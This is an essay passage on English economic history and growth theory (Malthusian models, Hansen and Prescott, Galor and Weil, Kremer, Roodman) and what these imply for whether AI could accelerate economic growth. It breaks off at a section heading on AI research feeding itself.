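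By Humphries and Weisdorf's count, people were working many more days a year, which raised annual incomes even though daily wages were flat. This could help explain why population grew so fast despite its weak response to income. When Bouscasse and colleagues use these incomes in their model, it reproduces most of the increase in population between 1740 and 1860.

Population growth probably does not explain the whole stall. Output per person rose by 0.56 percent a year between 1780 and 1801, and in the simple Malthusian model wages would have risen with it. Some of the difference can be explained by labourers working more days a year, which raises their annual output but not their daily wage. A rising share of profits could also have contributed. The historian Robert Allen agrees that population growth was necessary for the stall, but he also attributes it partly to the slow accumulation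 of capital and the difficulty of substituting capital for labour.

The episode's implications for AI depend on the balance between these causes. If pressure on land was the main cause, a repeat is unlikely, because it could not hold wages down for long in a modern economy. If the gains went largely to the owners of machines, the same could happen again. Bouscasse and colleagues note that research on automation and AI has revived interest in this possibility.

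### Disputes about growth before 1760

Gregory Clark estimates that English productivity was no higher in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that it rose by 95 percent between 1500 and 1850. Clark calculates changes in productivity by averaging the changes in real wages, land rents and returns on capital. If workers, landowners and owners of capital all earn more for each unit they supply, the economy must be getting more out of its inputs.

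The method is sound. In an appendix, Bouscasse and colleagues apply it to their own data and get almost the same results as with their own method. The disagreement is about the data, and Clark's series has serious problems. To weight the three kinds of income, Clark has to assume how much of each input there was, for instance that every worker worked 300 days a year throughout six centuries. Rents before about 1650 are hard to measure because feudal tenancies were complicated. Clark's 2010 series shows them falling by 32 percent between 1250 and 1500, while the 2016 revision shows them rising by 45 percent. The 2010 productivity series also contained an error that created a false drop of more than a fifth around 1550. Clark conceded that the swings in the series, unless they come from measurement error, "imply quite inexplicable fluctuations in the performance of the preindustrial economy".

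Bouscasse and colleagues avoid the early rent data by inferring rents from their model, so their results depend more heavily on the model being right. But Allen separately estimates that agricultural productivity rose by 162 percent between 1500 and 1850, which supports their results.

Estimates of output also disagree with Clark, because they show growth long before 1600. In *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010) reconstructed farm output from medieval manor accounts, inventories of goods farmers left at death, and later farm records, and added industry and services. They found that English output per person grew by 0.20 percent a year between 1270 and 1700, enough to more than double it, while daily wages showed no such rise. They suggest that changes in the number of days worked could reconcile the output and wage estimates, and doubt that the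 wage records for the late Middle Ages are representative. If extra days of work explain the difference, part of the early growth in output came from people working more rather than from better methods.

Growth was also very uneven. Crafts and Mills estimate that output per person grew by only 0.03 percent a year before 1663, apart from a one-time rise of about 36 percent after the Black Death. It then grew by 0.84 percent a year until 1707, by 0.27 percent until 1822, and by 1.03 percent after that. They chose the years when the trend changes by eye, so these dates are approximate.

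Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, uses this unevenness to argue that sustained growth began only around 1800. In the same output figures, nearly all the growth in income per person between the 1270s and the 1750s took place in two half-centuries when the population fell, 1350–1400 and 1650–1700. Without the growth in those two periods, income per person in 1750 would have been only about 12 percent higher than in 1270. In every half-century before 1750 when the population grew, income per person fell or grew by less than 0.2 percent a year.

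Goldstone uses Holland to warn against reading too much into a spurt of growth. Between the 1540s and the 1590s, better ships, farming methods and uses of wind and peat raised Dutch income per person by about 56 percent, even though the population grew by 37 percent. Income per person then stopped rising, and in the first years of the nineteenth century it was only 4 percent higher than in the 1590s. Goldstone sees England's growth after 1650 as similar, a one-time gain from a boom in textile exports that happened to coincide with a slight fall in population.

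Falling population explains much of the income gain after the Black Death but can explain little of the later one. With the land elasticity that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate, a population decline of 0.1 percent a year would raise income by less than 0.1 percent a year, while income was growing by about 0.8 percent. The gain also lasted after the population recovered. According to figures cited by Crafts and Mills, England had 4.7 million people and output of about 6 pounds per person (at 1700 prices) in the early fourteenth century, compared with 5.2 million people and nearly 13 pounds per person in 1700. A purely Malthusian economy with unchanged technology could not have supported more people at twice the income, although longer working years may account for some of the rise.

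After 1700, population and income per person grew together, though slowly. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *British business cycles, 1270-1870*, find that recessions also tended to become smaller after about 1670 as the economy grew and diversified. This was more than stagnation, although Goldstone is right that growth was not fast and that no one in 1750 could have been sure it would last.

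### England in 1760

England was already growing slowly when it industrialized. By 1760, its productivity had been rising for well over a century. Income per person was also growing, though too slowly to add even a quarter over a seventy-year lifetime, and daily wages were not rising. England was still Malthusian in that more people meant lower wages, but only weakly, because any wage gain would have taken a century or more to disappear. The contrast with 2026 is therefore between slow and faster growth. But slow growth does not necessarily lead to a takeoff. Holland had grown faster than England for half a century, and its income then barely changed for two hundred years.

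## Two models of the exit from stagnation, and what they imply for a growing economy

Economists have explained the end of Malthusian stagnation in two main ways. In one kind of model, firms switch to a technology that does not need land. In the other, parents have fewer children and educate them more. Both start from an economy with flat incomes, so some of their steps might not occur in an economy that is already growing.

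### A technology that does not need land

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, describe an economy that makes a single good, which people can consume or invest. Firms know two ways of making it. One uses land, labour and capital, like a family farm, and the other uses only labour and capital, like a factory:

Farm: Y = F K^b L^(1−a−b) Z^a

Factory: Y = S K^c L^(1−c)

K is capital, L is the number of workers and Z is land. F is the productivity of farms, S is the productivity of factories, and a is the land elasticity. Doubling workers and capital doubles a factory's output but less than doubles a farm's, because the land stays the same.

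Both technologies exist from the beginning, and both improve at steady rates that the model takes as given. Firms use whichever pays. If W is the wage and r is the cost of renting a unit of capital, a factory makes a profit when

S > (r/c)^c (W/(1−c))^(1−c)

The right-hand side is the cost of making one unit of the good in a factory with a productivity of 1. If that cost is 30, a factory with a productivity of 25 spends 1.20 to make something worth 1.00, so nobody builds it. Factories appear once S passes 30. Farms never disappear, because land has no other use and the first few workers on it always produce enough to cover their wages.

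In a Malthusian economy, population growth absorbs the gains from better farming, so wages and the return on capital stay constant. The level that S must reach for factories to be profitable therefore stays constant too. Since S keeps rising, however slowly, it eventually reaches that level. Hansen and Prescott call the transition "inevitable" for this reason. It requires no change in the structure of the economy, whether in people's preferences, the two formulas or government policy. In the models by Robert Lucas and by Gary Becker and colleagues that they discuss, by contrast, an economy leaves stagnation only if the return to education changes.

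Before the switch, progress in factory technology has no effect on output because nobody uses it. Even perfect output figures for 1700 could not have shown whether the switch was ten or five hundred years away. A weakness of the model is that it does not explain why anyone would improve factory technology before it was used. Hansen and Prescott accept that bad policy could keep S low, and suggest that this may be why industrialization began in England and not in China, where the stock of useful knowledge may have been larger.

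In Hansen and Prescott's simulation, which runs in steps of 35 years, farms' share of labour and capital falls below 1 percent within three generations. The value of land also falls relative to output. In the United States, the value of farmland similarly fell from 88 percent of annual GDP in 1870 to 37 percent in 1929 and 9 percent in 1990. Hansen and Prescott think the 1990 figure would have been below 5 percent without farm subsidies.

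### The model with English numbers

Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, fit the same model to Gregory Clark's data for England from 1245 to 1845. The table shows their assumptions and the long-run growth each technology produces.

| | Farm technology | Factory technology |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of output | 65% | 65% |
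| Capital's share | 10% | 35% |
| Land's share | 25% | 0% |
| Productivity growth per year | 0.03% | just under 1% |
| Population growth per year | 0.12% | 0% |
| Growth of total output per year | 0.12% | 1.5% |
| Growth of income per person per year | 0% | 1.5% |

Hansen and colleagues chose the farm productivity rate so that the model would match England's average population growth between 1245 and 1745. Because capital keeps up with the population, output and population grow as they do in the simpler Malthusian model, at the rate of productivity growth divided by land's share, or 0.03/0.25 = 0.12 percent a year. At that rate, both double in about 590 years.

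In the factory economy, capital again grows as fast as output, but labour does not. Income per person grows at the rate of productivity growth divided by labour's share, or about 0.96/0.65 = 1.5 percent a year.

The two economies differ in whether they need land and in how fast their technology improves. If factories improved as slowly as farms, income per person would grow by 0.03/0.65, or about 0.05 percent a year, and would double in about 1,500 years. In this model, doing without land ends the stagnation, but nearly all of the later growth depends on the assumption that factory technology improves about thirty times as fast as farm technology.

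This seems to conflict with the finding by Bouscasse and colleagues that land's falling importance accounted for a large part of Britain's acceleration. The results differ partly because they apply to different periods. Pressure on land lowers income growth in proportion to population growth, and in the century after 1760 England's population grew by about 1 percent a year, roughly eight times the medieval average. Reducing dependence on land therefore raised income growth much more in that century than it would have before, or than it does in the model's long run, where population is constant.

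### Why the switch came when it did

The model does not predict the date of the Industrial Revolution. Hansen and colleagues set factory productivity in 1745 to 25, the smallest whole number that clears the hurdle in that year. They had it grow by 10 percent every 25 years until 1870, and by 27 percent every 25 years from 1895. They chose the slower early rate so that population growth would keep rising with income until at least 1870, as it did in England. Some of the nineteenth-century acceleration is therefore built into the simulation by assumption.

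In the first 25 years, factories use 31 percent of the capital and 12 percent of the labour. Their share of capital passes 95 percent in 1870, and their share of labour does so in 1895. The switch takes more than a century even though the new technology makes the same good as the old one and workers can move freely.

Hansen and colleagues test whether the date of the switch depends on farming. In Clark's figures, farm productivity peaks around 1445 and then falls steeply. The peak raised wages, which raised the hurdle for factories far above what they could have cleared at the time. Hansen and colleagues rerun the model without the fall, letting farm productivity grow slowly from its peak. The switch still begins in 1745, because more productive farms support a larger population, which brings wages and the hurdle back to their usual level well before then. Only a large rise in farm productivity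 shortly before 1745 would have delayed the switch.

How strongly population responds to income therefore matters more for the date than the problems with Clark's 2010 series, which Hansen and colleagues use. In the simulation, doubling living standards raises population growth from about 0.1 to 2 percent a year. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate a much weaker response for England. If they are right, wages could have stayed high for centuries after a run of good farming, and factories would have appeared later.

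High wages are also purely an obstacle in the model, since factories have to pay them. Pezzey, Stern and Lu (2017) reach a different view of scarcity by letting inventors choose which technology to improve. In their model of Britain, one sector burns wood, available in a fixed quantity, and the other burns coal, available at a fixed price. Scarce wood makes improving coal-using technology more attractive. An industrial revolution is not inevitable, because inventors may keep improving the wood-burning sector instead.

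### A hurdle that rises with wages

In Hansen and Prescott's model, the productivity level at which the new technology becomes worth using stays constant because wages don't grow before the switch. In an economy where wages grow, a new technology that employs workers becomes more expensive to use each year. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2025), in *On the Transition to Sustained Growth*, derive the exact condition for the switch in a simpler version of the model without capital. Productivity in the new technology has to grow faster than income per person in the old economy.

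Suppose that a new technology is half as productive as it needs to be and improves by 3 percent a year. In a stagnant economy, it becomes productive enough after 23 years. If wages grow by 1.6 percent a year, roughly the rate at which income per person grows in today's advanced economies, it takes about 50 years. A technology that improves by only 1 percent a year would become productive enough after 70 years in the stagnant economy, but never in the growing one. In this respect, a growing economy is harder to transform than a stagnant one.

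The hurdle rises faster for a new technology that uses more labour. In Hansen and Prescott's modern economy, wages rise but the return on capital is constant, so their formula implies that the hurdle rises at the rate of wage growth multiplied by labour's share of the new technology's costs. If wages grow by 1.6 percent a year, the hurdle rises by 1.6 percent a year for a technology that uses only labour, by about 1 percent if labour makes up 65 percent of costs, and by 0.16 percent if it makes up 10 percent.

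Neither pair of economists models a technology that uses no labour, but the formula covers that case too. With c = 1, it reduces to S > r. If capital earns 12 percent a year before depreciation in its ordinary uses, fully automated production becomes worthwhile once $100 of equipment produces more than $12 of output a year, whatever the wage. This hurdle stays nearly constant as the economy grows, whereas the hurdle for AI that assists workers would rise. Any steady improvement in a labour-free technology in 2026 would therefore eventually make it worthwhile, just as it would have for a land-free technology in 1700.

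Once the switch begins, growth in Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke's model rises gradually towards its new rate as workers leave the old technology. They test this by treating the old technology as farming. In the model, the farm share of employment falls by a constant percentage each year, so they project the recent rate of decline backwards to the year in which everyone would have farmed. This puts the start of the transition in 1812 for the United Kingdom, 1875 for the United States, 1965 for India and 1977 for China. British and American income growth was higher after these dates than before, although the estimates don't use income data.

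The British date is hard to take literally, because most English workers had already left farming by 1700. The model also implies that growth approaches its long-run rate as fast as farm employment declines. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke find annual persistence of 0.979 in British farm employment and 0.997 in income growth. They describe these values as almost equal, but they imply that half the gap to the long-run level closes in about 33 years for farm employment and about 230 years for income growth. The American figures are much closer, at 22 and 30 years.

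### Fewer children and more schooling

Hansen and Prescott assume that population growth falls once people become rich enough. Galor and Weil (1997) try to explain why in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, which divides history into three regimes. In the Malthusian regime, technology improves slowly and income is flat. In the Post-Malthusian regime, higher income still raises population growth, but technology improves fast enough for income to rise anyway. Total output in western Europe grew by 0.3 percent a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6 percent between 1700 and 1820, and population growth accounted for two thirds of output growth in both periods. In the Modern Growth regime, richer people have fewer children. Population growth accounted for 40 percent of western Europe's output growth in 1820–1870 but only 20 percent in 1929–1990.

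Galor and Weil think that parents began to have fewer children because technology was changing faster, not because they were richer. They build on the economist Theodore Schultz's argument that where farming methods have stayed the same for generations, children learn all they need by watching their parents, and school adds little. When methods change quickly, what parents know goes out of date. The ability to judge unfamiliar methods becomes valuable, and schooling helps develop it.

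Parents in the model divide their time between work and children. Once they have secured the minimum consumption they need, they spend a fixed share of their time on children, however rich they become. Suppose this share is 20 percent and a child without schooling takes up 10 percent of a parent's time. Each child in the model has one parent, so one child per adult keeps the population constant.

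At first, wages are so low that parents work 90 percent of the time to meet their basic needs. They have time for one child, and the population is constant. Then, in the Post-Malthusian regime, better technology raises wages by an eighth. Basic needs now take 80 percent of the parents' time, and they have two children, so the population doubles in a generation. Finally, technology changes so fast that parents want to educate their children, which doubles the time each child takes. Parents still devote 20 percent of their time to children, but that is now enough for only one. Wages can keep rising without increasing the population.

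The takeoff begins without any outside event. Galor and Weil assume that technology improves faster when the population is larger. While the population is small, progress is too slow to make schooling worthwhile, so parents provide none. As the population grows, progress gradually speeds up until schooling becomes worthwhile. Educated children then make technology improve even faster, which further raises the value of schooling, and the economy moves to a state with high education and rapid progress. For some intermediate population sizes, both the slow and the fast state are stable. The economy stays in the slow one because it started there, although a large enough shock could have moved it to the fast one early.

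English history fits the broad outline. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 5.2 years for those born in 1852–1856 and 9.1 years for those born in 1897–1906. Annual births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Some direct evidence also supports Schultz's argument. Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig found that new crop technology in India during the Green Revolution raised the return to schooling, and that more children then enrolled in school.

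The timing is less convincing, because schooling more than doubled before English birth rates began to fall in the 1870s. Galor and Weil can account for the delay. Rising income lets poor parents afford more children while schooling makes each child more costly, and the first effect may be stronger for a while. But their model does not predict how long it stays stronger, so almost any delay would be consistent with the model.

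### What rich countries have already used up

Rich countries have already reduced their dependence on land and seen births fall, so neither change can do much more for their growth. In much of Africa and South Asia, where a large share of workers still farm, the move out of farming can continue to raise growth, but it would do so with or without AI.

A further fall in births would mainly shrink the future workforce of rich countries. Poorer countries may still benefit from lower birth rates, though Galor and Weil warn that their model does not fully fit countries developing today. These countries can import technology regardless of their population size, and imported medicine has made their populations grow faster than Europe's ever did.

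One advantage of the modern starting point is that if output growth rose sharply in a rich country today, nearly all of the increase would go into income per person from the start. In western Europe before 1820, two thirds of output growth went into supporting more people, so an acceleration showed up in incomes only slowly.

Schooling cannot expand on the same scale again either. Average schooling in England roughly quadrupled over the nineteenth century, and quadrupling it again from 9 years would keep people in education until they were past 40. Education could still improve in other ways, and rapid change from AI might raise its value, as Schultz's argument suggests. But that argument assumes that it is people who work out how to use new methods. If AI systems did that more cheaply, faster change could lower the return to schooling. Galor and Weil expect the initial disruption from a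 new technology to favour educated workers, but its lasting effect may be to make skills less necessary, as they think parts of the Industrial Revolution did.

### Labour in the place of land

A new technology could again let production grow without more of a scarce input, this time labour. Firms can build more machines and computers but not more workers, and the world's population grows by less than 1 percent a year. AI might allow firms to produce more without more people, as coal allowed England to produce more without more pasture and woodland. Erdil and Besiroglu make this point when they describe AI workers as an input that can grow through investment.

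The mathematics is similar in the two cases, but labour's share of output replaces land's. With productivity growth of 1 percent a year and a labour share of 60 percent, income grows by about 1.7 percent a year. With a labour share of 30 percent it would grow by 3.3 percent, and with a share of 10 percent, by 10 percent. Explosive growth of 30 percent a year would require labour's share to fall to about 3 percent.

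The economy might take a very long time to reach these long-run rates. Suppose that labour's share fell to 3 percent overnight without changing output, in an economy with a constant workforce and capital worth three times its annual output. If the economy invested a quarter of its output and 5 percent of its capital wore out each year, growth would start at a little over 4 percent and take about three centuries to reach 30 percent. Capital would first have to become several times as productive, and productivity growth of 1 percent a year would achieve that only slowly. So doing without labour would not be enough to produce explosive growth soon. As with factories in Hansen and Prescott's model, the new technology would also have to improve much faster than the old one.

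Labour differs from land in two ways. First, workers were poor when land was scarce, but they are well paid now because labour is scarce. The factories gave English workers an alternative to crowded farms and in time raised their wages. A labour-free technology would draw capital away from workplaces that employ people, and wages could fall if it improved quickly enough. Second, although the owners of the scarce input lose importance in both cases, in England they were landlords, and now they would be most of the population.

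Second, labour has many more uses than land. Land provided mainly food, fodder, fuel and materials, and coal could replace much of that. People do thousands of different jobs, and demand for some of them, such as health care, rises as incomes grow. Hansen and Prescott avoid this problem by assuming that farms and factories make the same good, so factories can take over almost the whole economy. If AI produced only some goods, their prices would fall as it made more of them. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke show that the price of a new technology's output can be treated as part of its productivity. A falling price would then offset some of the technical progress, and the technology might stop spreading while much of the economy still depended on people.

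If AI were already making the economy less dependent on labour, labour's share of income should be falling, as land's did in England. The American figures are ambiguous. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers in nonfarm businesses received 53.0 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. But most of the decline came before modern AI. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that the share had stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Haver Analytics, which excludes taxes on production and imports, finds that the share fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022. On that measure, the further decline that many expect from AI had not happened by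 early 2026.

The longer decline is also a reason not to read too much into the labour share. It has fallen by at least 3 percentage points a decade since 2001, slightly faster than land's estimated share of English output fell between 1760 and 1860. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that output per hour grew by only 1.5 percent a year in the twelve years to late 2019 and has grown by 2.2 percent a year since, the same as the average since 1947. Labour's share can fall because firms gain more power over prices or wages, even if production depends on people as much as before.

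The amount of labour that goes into AI itself would be more informative. AI services depend on chip factories, data centres and power stations that people still have to build and run. As long as that is true, a shortage of workers can limit the supply of AI as well as the rest of the economy.

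## The loop between population and new ideas, and its break

In a Malthusian economy, better technology leads to more people and leaves incomes where they were. But some of those extra people will have useful ideas. If larger populations invent more, the population growth that kept people poor would also have made technology improve faster. Galor and Weil assume an effect of this kind. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built an account of history on it and tested it on population figures that go back a million years.

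### More people, more inventors

Kremer starts from the textbook Malthusian model and assumes that population adjusts at once, so that income per person never changes. Population then grows at g/a, where g is productivity growth and a is the land elasticity. The new part is an explanation of g. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, however many other people there are. Any number of people can use an idea at the same time, which is not true of a plough or a field. Twice as many people therefore have twice as many ideas, everyone can use all of them, and productivity grows twice as fast:

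g = b P

P is population, and b measures how inventive the average person is. Population growth, n, is then

n = (b/a) P

So the growth rate of the population is proportional to its size. Suppose that every billion people add half a percentage point to yearly growth. A population of one billion reaches two billion after 100 years, four billion after another 50 and eight billion after another 25. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 200 years, at which point the population would be infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and it can go on for a long time without any rise in income.

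Kremer fitted the equation to estimates of world population up to 1990 and found that each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more yearly growth. The table applies that estimate to a few years from his data and to 2026.

| Year | World population (billions) | Yearly growth implied by Kremer's estimate | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
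| 1000 | 0.27 | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 0.43 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 0.90 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1.63 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 2026 | about 8.3 | 4.3% | 0.8% |

The line follows the broad rise in growth for most of two thousand years, though it misses long interruptions, and then fails completely. In Kremer's figures, the world's population did not grow between 200 and 400, and it fell in the fourteenth century. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated a similar curve and announced, presumably in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

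In the theory, the population that matters is everyone who shares ideas, which over long periods means the whole world. The theory therefore does not imply that populous countries should be rich or fast-growing. Kremer points out that Belgium has fewer people than Zaire but can use ideas from everywhere.

Kremer ran a sharper test by comparing populations that had no contact with each other. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. The larger regions presumably started with more people, so they should have advanced faster. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, with 0.36 people per square kilometre. Australia was populated by hunter-gatherers, with 0.026 people per square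 kilometre. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If size were unrelated to progress, the chance of the five regions ranking in exactly this order would be 1 in 120.

But five regions are too few to rule out other explanations, such as the Old World having more wild plants and animals suited to farming. Kremer's model also fits the order of the regions better than the sizes of the differences between them. It reaches the Old World's density only if population affects growth about six times as strongly as it does in the world figures, and even then it gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density.

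### When ideas get harder to find

The equation g = bP assumes that inventing never becomes harder. The economist Charles Jones objected that productivity growth failed to rise after the Second World War, although population did. Suppose instead that after each 1 percent rise in productivity, it takes d percent more research effort to keep productivity growing at the same rate. Whether growth speeds up then depends on how much extra research the rise in productivity brings about. In the Malthusian model it leads to 1/a percent more people, and so to 1/a percent more research. Growth accelerates if

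1/a > d

Kremer thinks a generous figure for the land elasticity is about one third, so a 1 percent rise in productivity leads to 3 percent more people. The values he uses to reconcile Jones's objection with the historical record imply a d of only 0.5. With those numbers, the loop is much stronger than the growing difficulty of research. The outcome depends on which of the two is stronger, and the same comparison will come up again with AI.

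### Roodman's simulated histories

David Roodman, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, modelled total output instead of population. Without its random part, the equation in Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is

growth rate of Y = s Y^B − δ

Y is gross world product, s reflects how much people invest and how well, and δ is a small loss from wear and forgetting. B determines how the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant, and if B is 1, it rises in proportion to output, much as in Kremer's model. If B is above zero, output can reach infinity at a finite date. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a margin of error of about 0.1. At that value, an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast.

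Roodman's model is unusual in how it treats randomness. It adds a random shock at every moment and lets each one influence all later growth, using mathematics that economists had developed for pricing stock options. A plague, for example, leaves behind a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly for a long time, and a lucky invention has the opposite effect. The simple way to fit a curve to history misses these lasting effects because it treats every departure from the curve as a separate error.

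Each run of the model produces a different history. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) plots twenty of them, all starting from the world of 10,000 BCE. In one, output explodes before 3000 BCE, while in others it still has not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion date over many runs is 1527. The real world stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, which is a good fit for so few parameters. When the runs start from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, give or take 16 years.

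Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman takes the result as a sign that the growth process is unstable rather than as a prediction. He thinks the process could lead to a collapse as well as a boom. When his model includes natural resources that a growing economy depletes, output shoots up and then crashes.

The good fit is also less impressive than it looks, because Roodman chose the parameters to fit the whole record. In a harder test, he fitted the model only to the data up to a given date and checked how well it predicted the next observation. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those predictions included the earlier surge. The four observations since 1990 were all unusually low. So the nineteenth century looks like a break with the past after all, and so does the recent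 period, when growth was slower than the model predicted.

That second departure has become large. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Output growth slowed less, partly because China and other poor countries were catching up. If world output followed a smooth curve with Roodman's value of B and reached infinity in 2047, it would be growing by nearly 9 percent a year in 2026, but it is growing by about 3 percent.

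### A long acceleration or a single transition

Both models use the population atlas by McEvedy and Jones, whose early figures Guinnane considers little more than guesses. Roodman finds that multiplying or dividing the oldest figures by almost three moves the median date by only a few years. A consistent error in one direction would therefore change the result little, but this test doesn't cover individual figures being wrong in different directions.

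*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Garfinkel also fitted a growth curve to only the population data up to 1700. The exponent linking growth to size, which corresponds to Roodman's B, could lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. Because that range includes zero, the data before 1700 cannot exclude constant growth with a lot of noise. Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition from slow to fast growth over a few centuries explains the record at least as well.

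There are other reasons to doubt a steady loop. China had perhaps thirty times as many people as Britain but made little technical progress while Britain industrialized. Much of China's growth over the previous 1,600 years seems to have come from new crops, newly cleared land and larger markets, and little from better machines. Economic historians mostly describe the Industrial Revolution as the removal of some barrier, such as reliance on plants and animals for energy.

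Garfinkel adds that Kremer's model may stop predicting acceleration if one of its parameters is estimated from recent data, because the condition 1/a > d may then fail. Roodman cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, from American data for 1930 to 2015, that puts d at 3.1. With the land elasticity of 0.54 that Bouscasse and colleagues find for England, a 1 percent rise in productivity leads to only 1.9 percent more people. That is less than the 3.1 percent needed to sustain the growth rate, so growth would have slowed. But modern research laboratories may be a poor guide to medieval farmers, and ideas may have been easier to find when fewer people had looked for them.

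In a long reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too poor to use, but thinks that discarding them removes only one piece of evidence for a long acceleration. Growth clearly kept rising after 1500, when the data are better, and a model with three separate constant growth rates fits that period very badly, even though it has more parameters and so should fit better.

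Christiano's argument about the earlier period depends heavily on the estimate for the year 1. If the world grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and the world only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is quite plausible, and the evidence for acceleration before 1500 largely disappears.

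Garfinkel answers that we would expect growth to rise after 1500 if the transition took a few hundred years. Part of the rise may also have been a fluke, since potatoes and maize arrived from the Americas and fed a larger population in Europe and Asia.

Neither Garfinkel nor Christiano thinks history rules out a further acceleration. Garfinkel notes that two past jumps would by themselves suggest better than even odds of another, and Christiano's own reading of the long-run trend is "maybe, maybe not". They differ more on whether the size of the economy matters. If growth depends on size, the much larger economy of 2026 is closer to its next acceleration than the economy of 1700 was. If the Industrial Revolution came from the removal of a barrier, we can infer little from size and need to know what the barrier is now. English productivity growth began around 1600 and rose slowly, which fits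 either a noisy loop or a long transition. But England had only about 5 million people in 1700, so world population can at most explain why an industrial revolution happened at some point, not why it began in England.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

In the richest countries, growth in income per person has stayed close to 2 percent a year since about 1900. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes this to the demographic transition. From about 1880, higher output no longer led to more people, and so no longer led to more ideas.

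In Kremer's fuller model, the loop itself causes the demographic transition that ends it, without a separate cause. Populations can grow only so fast, so once technology improves faster than population can keep up, income starts to rise. At high incomes people have fewer children, and the acceleration stops.

Growth did not fall back to zero, because research effort went on rising for other reasons. If effort grows at r percent a year, productivity growth settles at

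g = r/d

If productivity grew faster than this rate, research difficulty would rise faster than effort and growth would slow, while slower productivity growth would let effort rise faster than difficulty and growth would pick up. With Kremer's d of 0.5, productivity can grow 2 percent a year if research effort grows 1 percent a year, in line with population. With Bloom's d of 3.1, effort has to grow 6.2 percent a year for the same result.

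The higher figure seems closer to recent experience. Davidson notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about eighty years while income growth has stayed constant. The number of researchers grew mainly because a rising share of people went into research, not because of population growth. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about the same rate. The share of people in research cannot rise forever, so Davidson considers stagnation this century highly plausible too.

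This makes the modern baseline less secure than its long record of steady growth suggests. If the number of human researchers grows more slowly in the coming decades, some of AI's contribution to research will only offset that slowdown. An economy growing at 3 percent with AI might have grown at 2 percent without it.

### AI workers in place of more people

Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, thinks AI could restore the loop, because higher output would pay for more AI workers, which would produce more ideas.

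How much work would AI have to take over? Let f be the share of output that goes to inputs nobody can increase, such as land and the work that only people can do, and suppose that the economy reinvests a constant fraction of its output in everything else. A 1 percent rise in productivity then eventually raises output by 1/f percent, and spending on research rises with it. This is the Malthusian condition again, with f in place of the land elasticity:

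1/f > d

Because money now buys research, d has to measure how much more spending each improvement requires. Roodman reworks Bloom's estimate this way and gets a d of 4, so growth accelerates only if f is below a quarter. In today's economy, labour alone receives more than half of output, so a 1 percent rise in productivity brings less than 2 percent more output, well short of the 4 percent needed. This is why investment in machines and research did not keep growth accelerating after the link to population broke. If AI could do enough of the work to bring f down to 10 percent, the same rise in productivity would bring 10 percent more output, and growth would accelerate.

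Land's share in England in 1700 was about half, by Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate, and this weakened the loop between people and ideas. Land's share is now small, so by this calculation an economy in which AI did nearly all the work would have a stronger loop. The calculation assumes that the shares stay constant as the economy grows. If the tasks left to people turned out to be weak links, the share of output going to those tasks could rise again and slow growth.

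The condition also helps explain a result that the economists Trammell and Korinek draw from a range of growth models. Automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research as well would raise growth further, but automating research alone might not be enough. While people still do most of the production, f stays high, and each improvement yields too little extra output to support the next.

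Davidson offers two other reasons to take explosive growth seriously. First, models that economists designed to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century also tend to predict explosive growth if machines can fully replace labour. Second, even for someone who trusts none of the models, growth has risen a great deal before, so 120 steady years are weak grounds for ruling out another rise. Economists have been far more sceptical. In the survey that Davidson relies on, every respondent thought it at least 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. However, the organizers had shown them growth rates only for the twentieth century and had not asked about advanced AI.

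### When AI research feeds itself

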